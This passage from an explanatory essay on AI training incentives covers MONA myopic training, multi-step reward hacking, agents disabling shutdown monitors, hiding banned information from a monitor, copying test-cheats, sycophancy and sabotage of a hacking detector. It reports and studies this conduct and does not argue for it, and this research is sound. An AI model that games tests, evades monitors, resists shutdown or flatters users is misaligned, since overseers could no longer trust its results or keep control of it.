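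In a grid like this one, agents trained on the transformed reward usually behaved as intended, while those trained in four other ways almost never did. Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, but only by describing the goal in the prompt. The models could pass their coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. Models told simply to pass the tests disabled the monitor 73.4% of the time when they knew they could. With the transformed goal the rate was 1.0%, though they still cheated in about 92% of cases.

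Hudson's method addresses obedience, one of the three conditions in the shutdown game, and leaves the other two to the original goal. Like utility indifference, it values actions as though updates would never take effect. An agent might therefore still disable the update channel if doing so saved time, and Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent shutdown as a side effect.

### Measuring the strength of an incentive

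The most direct measure of an instrumental control incentive is the gap between the two sides of its definition. This gap is 0.4 in the original recommender and 0.001 in the altered one. Computing it requires estimating a nested counterfactual, which is difficult. Carey concludes that researchers will have to add independence assumptions or find definitions that are easier to test.

For response incentives, Everitt and colleagues suggest measuring the value of information, which is how much more utility the agent can expect if it observes a variable before deciding. Calculating this requires a model of the environment and the best policy with and without the observation, but no nested counterfactual. In the chatbot example, seeing the request is worth 0.5 because it raises the best expected utility from 0 to 0.5. The value is the same for the chatbot that reverses every request, so it measures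 how much an instruction matters but not whether the system obeys it.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and Fox (2024) measure how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of a given utility function by comparing it with the behaviour a model predicts for a system pursuing that function. A team could use this to test whether a recommender acts as though polarised users were its goal, but the team would have to propose that goal and supply the causal model.

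*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of causal influence diagrams descriptive and proposes measuring an incentive by its elasticity, which is how much behaviour changes when the incentive changes. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision has zero elasticity, however its designers describe it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by comparing how often they take a permitted action when the action helps with their task and when it is useless.

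Measuring elasticity requires no nested counterfactual, but the result depends on the size of the change. If polarised users clicked political posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, an optimal recommender would still show them those posts, and its elasticity would appear to be zero. If the probability fell to 0.45, it would switch to apolitical posts. The team would therefore have to try a range of click rates, and retrain the recommender for each one if it no longer learns from new clicks.

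## Has an incentive property been trained into language models?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained one incentive property into a language model, in two small tasks. They designed their method, *MONA*, so that an agent gains nothing by acting now to make high reward easier to get later. Sebastian Farquhar, the MONA paper's first author, also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives.

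The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that gets high reward only through a combination of steps. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own code and then write code that passes only those tests.

### Training one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

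The first term is the reward for the present step. The sum adds the expected rewards from every later step up to the last, T. The number γ can make distant rewards count for less.

MONA replaces the whole sum with one number from an overseer:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained only on $r^I$ might never learn to prepare for anything. The approval reward lets it learn long plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer.

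Suppose a recommender shows a moderate user one post a day, with the original click rates, but a political post now polarises the user only after they decide whether to click.

| First day's post | Clicks on first day | Best possible clicks on second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Political | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ordinary training favours the political post, which gets fewer clicks on the first day but leads to more on the second. MONA credits the post shown on the first day only with that day's clicks, so if an editor approves equally of both posts, the recommender shows the apolitical one.

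MONA would not remove the original recommender's incentive to polarise. The political post changes the user's opinion before the click, so it would still earn its 0.8 on the same step.

### Which control incentives remain

The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the effect on incentives. When an ordinary agent chooses $a_i$, it has an instrumental control incentive on all the states $s_i, \ldots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \ldots, r_T$. A MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but on none of the later states or rewards. (In the theorem's diagram, unlike in the formulas above, $s_i$ comes after $a_i$.)

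The proof uses the path criterion. For an ordinary agent, every later reward is part of the utility, and the action reaches it along the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

A MONA agent's action affects the same later states, but its utility consists only of $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and no later state has a path to either. Because a path shows only that an incentive is possible, the agent may not have all three remaining incentives.

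MONA drops every later reward, so it doesn't need the nested counterfactual that a path-specific objective uses to score the reward that passes through the delicate state. Designers don't have to choose a default action or model how users' opinions develop, and a recanting witness isn't a problem. In the two-day example, training needs only the editor's judgement and the 0.4 and 0.5 that the platform observes on the first day.

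A mistake in the editor's judgement doesn't bring back the incentive to influence later states. But MONA also removes the incentive to build loyalty for the sake of later clicks, so designers who want loyalty have to get the editor to approve of posts that seem likely to build it.

*MONA* also treats the recommender from *Agent Incentives*, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, as a special case in which the prediction serves as the approval and the environment gives no reward.

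### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the main language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct. Gemini then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The rating counted for a tenth as much as the code reward. No part of the reward depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

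The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the code reward also counted towards the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, one agent tested its code only on a list already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that neither group had seen.

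MONA removes the agent's incentive to write easy tests without giving it an incentive to write thorough ones. Suppose both kinds of test get the full 0.1 for correctness, and the code passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ignoring the length penalty, an ordinary agent gets 1.1 with easy tests and 0.8 with thorough ones. A MONA agent gets 0.1 at the first step with either kind, so both choices are optimal.

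In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) raised this problem with Lindner, who led the research on the coding task. Lindner thought the rater, though told to judge correctness, probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests. He considered this realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The team didn't try a rater that judged correctness alone.

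The rater's preferences can't explain why only the ordinary agents learned to cheat, because both groups had the same rater. But they may be why the MONA agents wrote good tests, since the rater's slight preference for good work was enough once an agent had nothing to gain later from bad work.

### The loan task and the camera

In the other language-model task, an agent summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary agents learned to include the information in a form the monitor missed. They did so even when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. MONA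 agents did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect their decisions.

The team also tried a series of auctions between two agents. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Agents with ordinary training sometimes tried taking turns but ended up competing normally, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

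Longer plans were easier to study in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. But the agent gets 1 point for every box it pushes in, so it can earn 2 points by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

The researchers produced the approval reward by training a policy that pushes in just one box, then approving each action according to how well that policy would do afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so it earns no extra approval. With this approval, MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera.

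MONA could also undo the behaviour once an agent had learned it. When training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA taught it to push in one box instead. This is evidence that MONA does not work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

### Noisy approval and longer horizons

A real overseer would make mistakes, so the researchers added random noise to the approval. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one (MONA proper) to the full 50. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Lindner told Filan that even with noise, a fairly wide range of roughly five to 15 steps was safe.

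With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. The range of safe horizons widened when more boxes were needed to block the camera. Designers usually won't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

Lindner called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A bias towards actions that set up a hack would be worse, because training would reinforce it every time. He expected such biases to be rare but considered this an open question.

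Looking further ahead doesn't always bring an agent closer to the best plan. *MONA* gives an example with two paths of three steps each. The rewards below are the ones Lindner recalled in the interview.

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

Agents that look one or three steps ahead take the upper path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path because it compares 9 with −9. Similarly, a myopic agent can take the first step of a multi-step reward hack because that step happens to look good. The team therefore couldn't prove in general that a short horizon rules out such hacks.

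### When approval depends on outcomes

The loan task also showed that approval can reintroduce the hack. In one version, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and that decision's score became the approval. This resembles decoupled approval in that the agent can't coordinate with its own later actions. But the agent still learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without being told the nationality. Training was still myopic, but the outcome now affected it through the approval.

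The paper lists six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| What the overseer does | How an agent could still gain from a hack |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | By making the action look useful |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | By making the action look useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor foresees the high reward and doesn't mention the hack |
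| Finishes the task themselves in an accurate simulator or the real world | By nudging the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | If the hack works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | In any way open to an ordinary agent |

The researchers expect the second method will often be the right choice. Recognising a good plan is easier than coming up with one, so the agent can learn things the overseer couldn't have thought of.

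Better forecasts can make approval more dangerous. In the two-day recommender, suppose the editor approves of each post according to an accurate forecast of the next day's clicks. The political post then scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the apolitical one 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the recommender again polarises the user. The paper proves more generally that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would get, a MONA agent learns a policy that maximises the ordinary total reward. The researchers offer this as proof that MONA can perform well, but it also means that the agent learns a hack whenever that is the best policy for the reward.

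A causal graph of a single run may not reveal the problem. It can show no path from later states to the approval even if developers trained the approval model on past outcomes. Kenton and colleagues had found the same fault in the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks.

Filan suggested that the dangerous overseer is one who only partly understands a plan, correctly predicting a good result but not noticing the bad means. For example, they might approve a corporate structure because it will be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from fraud. An overseer who doesn't see that a plan will lead to high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who sees exactly how it will do so can reject it. Lindner agreed that partial understanding could cause this problem, particularly with prediction markets, but thought the two safer cases were more likely.

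### Misleading the approver

Even with well-designed approval, the theorem leaves an incentive to influence $r_i^A$. The agent can gain by making its current action look better than it is, because the action affects what the overseer sees, which in turn affects the approval. The same applies to a chatbot that agrees with its users to get better ratings, because it can do so in a single reply.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that training language models on human ratings can make people more likely to approve of the models' incorrect answers, including in programming. Replacing the human with a learned verifier doesn't solve the problem, because models can exploit the verifier too.

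One possible remedy is a critic, a second AI that studies the agent's action and advises the human before they judge it. Ward and colleagues use the graph to explain why this leaves the incentive in place. The human still has to see the action, so the original path remains:

action → human's judgement → approval.

The critic adds another path:

action → critic's advice → human's judgement → approval.

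The agent now has an incentive to mislead the critic as well as the human. Removing both paths would require approval that didn't depend on the action, and the agent couldn't learn anything from such approval.

A critic can still change which action is best. Suppose an honest summary gets an approval of 0.7, while a misleading one gets 0.9 if nobody notices and 0 if the critic exposes it. If the critic catches half of the misleading summaries, they average 0.45, so the agent does better by being honest. If the agent finds a kind of error that the critic catches only a tenth of the time, misleading summaries average 0.81, and the agent does better by misleading. The graph is the same in both cases, so a team has to measure how often the critic succeeds. Ward and colleagues also warn that the critic and the agent might cooperate to manipulate the human.

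*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans because the explanations read fluently, and training on those approvals reinforces whatever weakened their judgement. MONA gives an agent no incentive to tire overseers now so that they approve its plans more easily later. But the agent may still tire them as a side effect, and it still benefits from writing a fluent explanation because the approval comes on the same step.

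In the coding task, some agents used another single-step hack, writing programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA isn't designed to prevent this, and the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to outweigh any reward gained this way.

They argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is progress, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to deceive the overseer and less chance to do damage. This depends on what counts as a step, and they recommend steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. Lindner gave the example of letting a research agent work for an hour and judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. For a very capable agent, a safe step might be too short to be useful.

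### Lost performance and other sources of bad behaviour

MONA usually earns less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. If that reward is a good measure of what people want, this is a real loss. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts, who only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

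The loss has a limit. If the approval accurately gives the future reward an expert would get after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent gets at least as much total reward as that expert. It can get more, because at each step it can choose an action that would leave the expert in a good position, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of it. Lindner thought this could make an AI research assistant much better than its overseers, since he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have come up with.

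Filan doubted that Move 37 was a good example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously as soon as they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur-level program, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Go games have a clear winner, so researchers could use this experiment to measure how much MONA reduces performance.

A MONA agent may also behave badly for reasons unrelated to the reward. Models pick up habits and perhaps goals from earlier training, and can depart from their training incentives. *MONA* describes a hypothetical agent that reasons about its situation and takes a step that commits its future selves to some goal. MONA training wouldn't reward this step for its later results, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it either.

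### Advice against using it yet

In 2025, the researchers advised developers not to train existing systems with MONA. They thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm, so they would lose performance for little benefit. They recommended better monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for AI systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't fully trust their monitor. Ordinary training against a weak monitor might teach a capable agent to evade it, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it. The paper compares this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

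Google DeepMind's broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also lists myopic training with approval as a way to reduce reward hacking, but notes that it lowers performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

More recent evidence weakens the claim that there is little reward hacking to prevent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models on text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. In several of them, the models got high visible reward while failing the hidden objective. The models had not been trained on these tasks, so MONA could not have prevented the failures. The researchers could detect them by checking the hidden objective. The case for using MONA now would be stronger if ordinary training were producing multi-step hacks that developers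 couldn't detect.

### Learning the approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which no real overseer would have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried replacing that policy with a learned model.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast from result files that the MONA team had released. He did not repeat the neural-network training runs, but he did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table of values. He then trained two classifiers on sampled behaviour, one to estimate the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the other to estimate the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

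| Agent | Blocked the camera to score more | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the original approval, released results | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned approver prevented hacking, but the agent lost most of its ability to do the task. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little chance to cheat. Heath makes the same point and attributes the low score mainly to too little training. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task properly or bring the hacking back.

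MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack, but Heath's second classifier needs examples that someone has labelled as hacking. An approver that learned only from people's judgements of single actions would test the original idea more closely.

### Uses since 2025

As of December 2026, Heath's appears to be the only published follow-up experiment on MONA. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method in a realistic setting but had found it too hard to train language models over many steps. He expected such training to be easier by mid-2025. In the online discussion of *MONA*, a member of the team wrote that its core researchers had moved on to other work.

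In one sense the property is already common. Lindner pointed out that developers usually train chatbots on human ratings of single replies, which is close to MONA. Such training gives a chatbot no reason to set up higher ratings later in the conversation. But the property is a by-product of how developers collect ratings, and it disappears when they train agents on the results of long tasks.

Some recent work on long tasks deliberately includes later outcomes in the reward for each step. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trains agents to play Freeciv, a strategy game in which the current score often predicts the winner poorly. The researchers replayed saved positions to see how they turned out, trained a judge on the results, and used its assessments as rewards during play. This improved training, but such a judge would undo MONA's protection if the final result could be hacked.

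## Do trained systems follow the incentives of their training?

The definitions of incentives and the proofs about methods such as MONA describe optimal policies. Training may stop short of the optimum, or it may lead toward a different optimum from the one the designers intended. Two systems trained with the same reward in the same environment can still learn to do different things because their learning algorithms differ.

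### Learning under a supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor sometimes replaces. Such an agent might learn to ignore the supervisor or to get around the supervision. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

They compared four learning algorithms. Three of these learn an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards

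$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and γ makes later rewards count for less. They differ in which next action $a'$ they use:

- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimate, even if the supervisor would never allow it.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the agent's policy picks, before any override.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that actually happens, after any override.

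The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tests whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. Without a supervisor, all four algorithms aim at the same optimal policy.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in the real world, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real world, and cheating adds 1 in either place. Before the agent does the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

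| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages follow from the rules of the task. Under those rules, an agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would get 1.8.

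Q-learning does badly because, when the supervisor overrides the agent and aborts the task, the agent updates its estimate for aborting but not its estimate for cheating. It therefore still values the real task as though cheating there would earn 3. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake about its current action, but it uses the −3 when estimating the value of choosing the real task, so it avoids that task. The evolution strategy compares complete policies, and the best of these behaves well only when the supervisor is checking.

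Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best ones to have, because their open cheating reveals the fault in the reward.

A causal influence diagram of the real environment admits an incentive to get around the supervisor, but two of the four algorithms did not follow it. Langlois and Everitt predicted each result by drawing a diagram of what that algorithm optimises, so the results don't refute the incentive analysis. The diagram for Q-learning leaves out the supervisor. Most examples in this literature show only the environment, however, and a team that draws its diagram this way could predict the wrong behaviour.

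Ignoring interference isn't always desirable. In two small grid worlds, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made their later movements erratic. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. Designers can get the desired behavior in both worlds if, in the whisky world, they record the action the agent intended, so that the algorithm treats drunkenness as part of the environment. This requires them to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should learn about.

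The proofs that these algorithms converge cover lookup tables, so they don't settle what large neural networks will do.

### An outer loop that brings an incentive back

Krueger and colleagues use terms that help describe these results. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually adopts it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In the supervisor experiment, the incentive to cheat only when unobserved was present for every algorithm but revealed only to the evolution strategy.

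One small test checks whether a learner that should care only about its present reward actually does. The learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that ignores the future should therefore defect, and a simple policy-gradient learner nearly always did.

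Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the process that copied the best recommenders in their simulation. A learner that has been cooperating tends to have a higher reward when the program compares the learners, so the program copies it. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own updates still did not use later rewards.

One algorithm, Q-learning, failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its data come from defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. This makes cooperation look better than it is for a learner that considers only the present step.

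Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation but largely fixed the problem in these tests, because another learner then benefited from each cooperative move.

The experiment confirms the incentive analysis, provided that the diagram includes everything that selects the final system. This condition is easy to miss. Suppose a company trains several versions of a recommender, each only on immediate clicks, and every month keeps the version whose users were most engaged. This monthly selection is an outer loop that favours versions whose users have become easier to engage, and a proof about the inner training does not cover it.

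### Several decisions and several agents

The actor-critic system, discussed earlier as a puzzle about drawing the graph, shows another way behaviour can depart from the single-decision theory. The actor's utility is the critic's score for its action, $Q(A)$, and the critic's utility is $-(R - Q(A))^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward.

In the recommender, the actor picks a post and the critic predicts its clicks. With the critic's scores fixed, the user's opinion has no effect on the actor's utility, so by the single-decision criterion the actor has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But an accurate critic scores the political post at 0.8 and the apolitical one at 0.5, so the actor picks the political post, which polarises the user. The actor behaves as if it had the incentive, because, like the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, it would switch posts after retraining if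 political ones stopped polarising people.

The mistake comes from treating the critic as fixed. Everitt and colleagues describe two usual ways of applying the single-decision theory to larger problems. The first, used here, is to assume that every decision but one follows a fixed policy. The second is to treat an agent's whole policy as a single decision that sets all its choices at once.

Analysing one agent's incentives while holding the other agents' policies fixed gives wrong answers when those agents would adapt. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can even lose by getting more information, because others may become more cautious. For example, suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to its seller, and is worth 2 more than that to a buyer. The price is 6. If neither can inspect the item, each gains 1 on average by trading. If the seller can inspect it, they will sell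 only when it is worth 0 to them and therefore 2 to the buyer. A buyer who knows this will refuse to pay 6, so the seller gains nothing.

Now suppose the seller can inspect the item and the buyer knows this. A sensible buyer realises that any item on offer is worth only 2 to them and refuses to pay 6. The seller gains nothing, so being able to inspect the item leaves them 1 worse off. If the buyer's policy stayed fixed, the seller would sell only the worthless items and gain 3 on average, so the inspection would seem to be worth 2.

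Treating the policy as one decision avoids this problem for a single agent but doesn't work for several agents with different goals. It also doesn't show which decision has the incentive. If a recommender shows a political post on Monday and gets extra clicks on Tuesday, the analysis shows an incentive on opinion but doesn't tie it to Monday's choice. This makes the analysis much less useful to anyone who wants to change how training credits each step.

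Everitt and colleagues report a complete graphical criterion for when an observation could be valuable to a single agent that makes several decisions, as long as the agent remembers enough of its past. For several agents, Kenton and colleagues write that researchers would have to develop a new concept of incentive to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

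Agents can also change one another's behaviour when nobody is training them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using released models whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were to avoid writing code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task.

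Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams had a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams could have differed in other ways, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high because the instructions now said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat.

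An incentive analysis can explain part of this. An agent trying to get its work accepted would learn from the sentence that passing the faulty test matters, and from the teammate's code how to pass it. But many agents also copied cheats that had failed to win acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. With an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

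Vaid suggests that the agent may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or may find in the record a method that works. The label experiments support the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Neither explanation requires the agent to expect any gain, so the incentive analysis does not cover much of this behaviour.

The effect also faded when the context changed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This suggests that the cheating depended mostly on the contents of the conversation, as we would expect if the weights never changed.

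Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

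Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how models rank may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The results also cover only programming problems with a single faulty test.

Cheating has spread in less controlled settings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques.

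Such incidents can exaggerate how easily cheating spreads between agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

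A model's behaviour when it acts alone may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group, which makes incentives harder to analyse in practice. An analysis that assumed the other agents would keep the policies they follow alone would have predicted a cheating rate of about 7%.

### Does reward become a model's goal?

Even with a single agent and a well-understood algorithm, there is a dispute about what training on a reward produces. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming something the model pursues. The simplest policy-gradient update shows why. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and gets reward $R$, training changes the network's weights, θ, by

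$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where α is the size of the learning step. This makes the action more likely if the reward is positive, and a larger reward has a larger effect. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to the action, but the network need not contain any representation of the reward. An action that the agent never tries gets no reinforcement, however much it would have earned.

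Suppose angry headlines get the most clicks throughout training. One recommender learns to predict clicks, and another learns to look for angry headlines. They show the same posts and earn the same reward. If users later tire of angry headlines, the first recommender changes its posts and the second doesn't. An incentive analysis correctly describes the first recommender, but nothing in the training data favours that recommender over the second.

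The usual reply is that strong optimisation narrows the gap. Longer and more varied training exposes the recommender to users who dislike angry headlines, and weakens any habit that reduces its clicks. Krueger and colleagues found some evidence for this in their recommender simulation. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, population-based training caused more drift in users' interests than ordinary training did. Below that level, it caused less, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

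The reply is also stronger if, like Kenton and colleagues, we count the training process as part of the agent. If the company uses new clicks to retrain the recommender that looks for angry headlines, the next version will drop those headlines. Over many rounds of retraining, the company's system follows the incentive even if no single version does.

I think the reply is right about behaviour in situations that training covers, but its argument has two limits. First, more training doesn't help when the algorithm optimises for something else, as with the Q-learning agent that kept choosing a task its supervisor always aborted. Second, better optimisation rules out goals that reduce reward in training, but a model with a perfect training record could still have any goal that leads to the same actions there.

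A model may also learn to pursue a visible stand-in for its reward. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained agents that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or score. Reinforcement learning could make an agent pursue the displayed number in kinds of task it had not trained on, to the detriment of the real task. An incentive analysis that treated the displayed number as the utility would predict something close to this. But the result also fits Turner's argument, because the agents learned to pursue a displayed number that had correlated with reward.

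### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

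This confirms the incentive analysis. The diagram has a path from the reply through the user's feelings and the rating to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on those feelings.

The confirmation is limited because OpenAI combined several changes and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The diagram also couldn't have predicted the timing, because developers had long trained chatbots on human judgements, which already created a similar path. The weight of that path relative to the other rewards changed, and a graph doesn't show this.

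OpenAI's checks before the release also show how an incentive can mislead the people looking for it, since a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave this result more weight than the doubts of some expert testers who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

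### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model trained under a known incentive to cheat. They gave the model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in Anthropic's real training environments, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail.

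The model learned to cheat, as an incentive analysis would predict. But it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool about 12% of the time.

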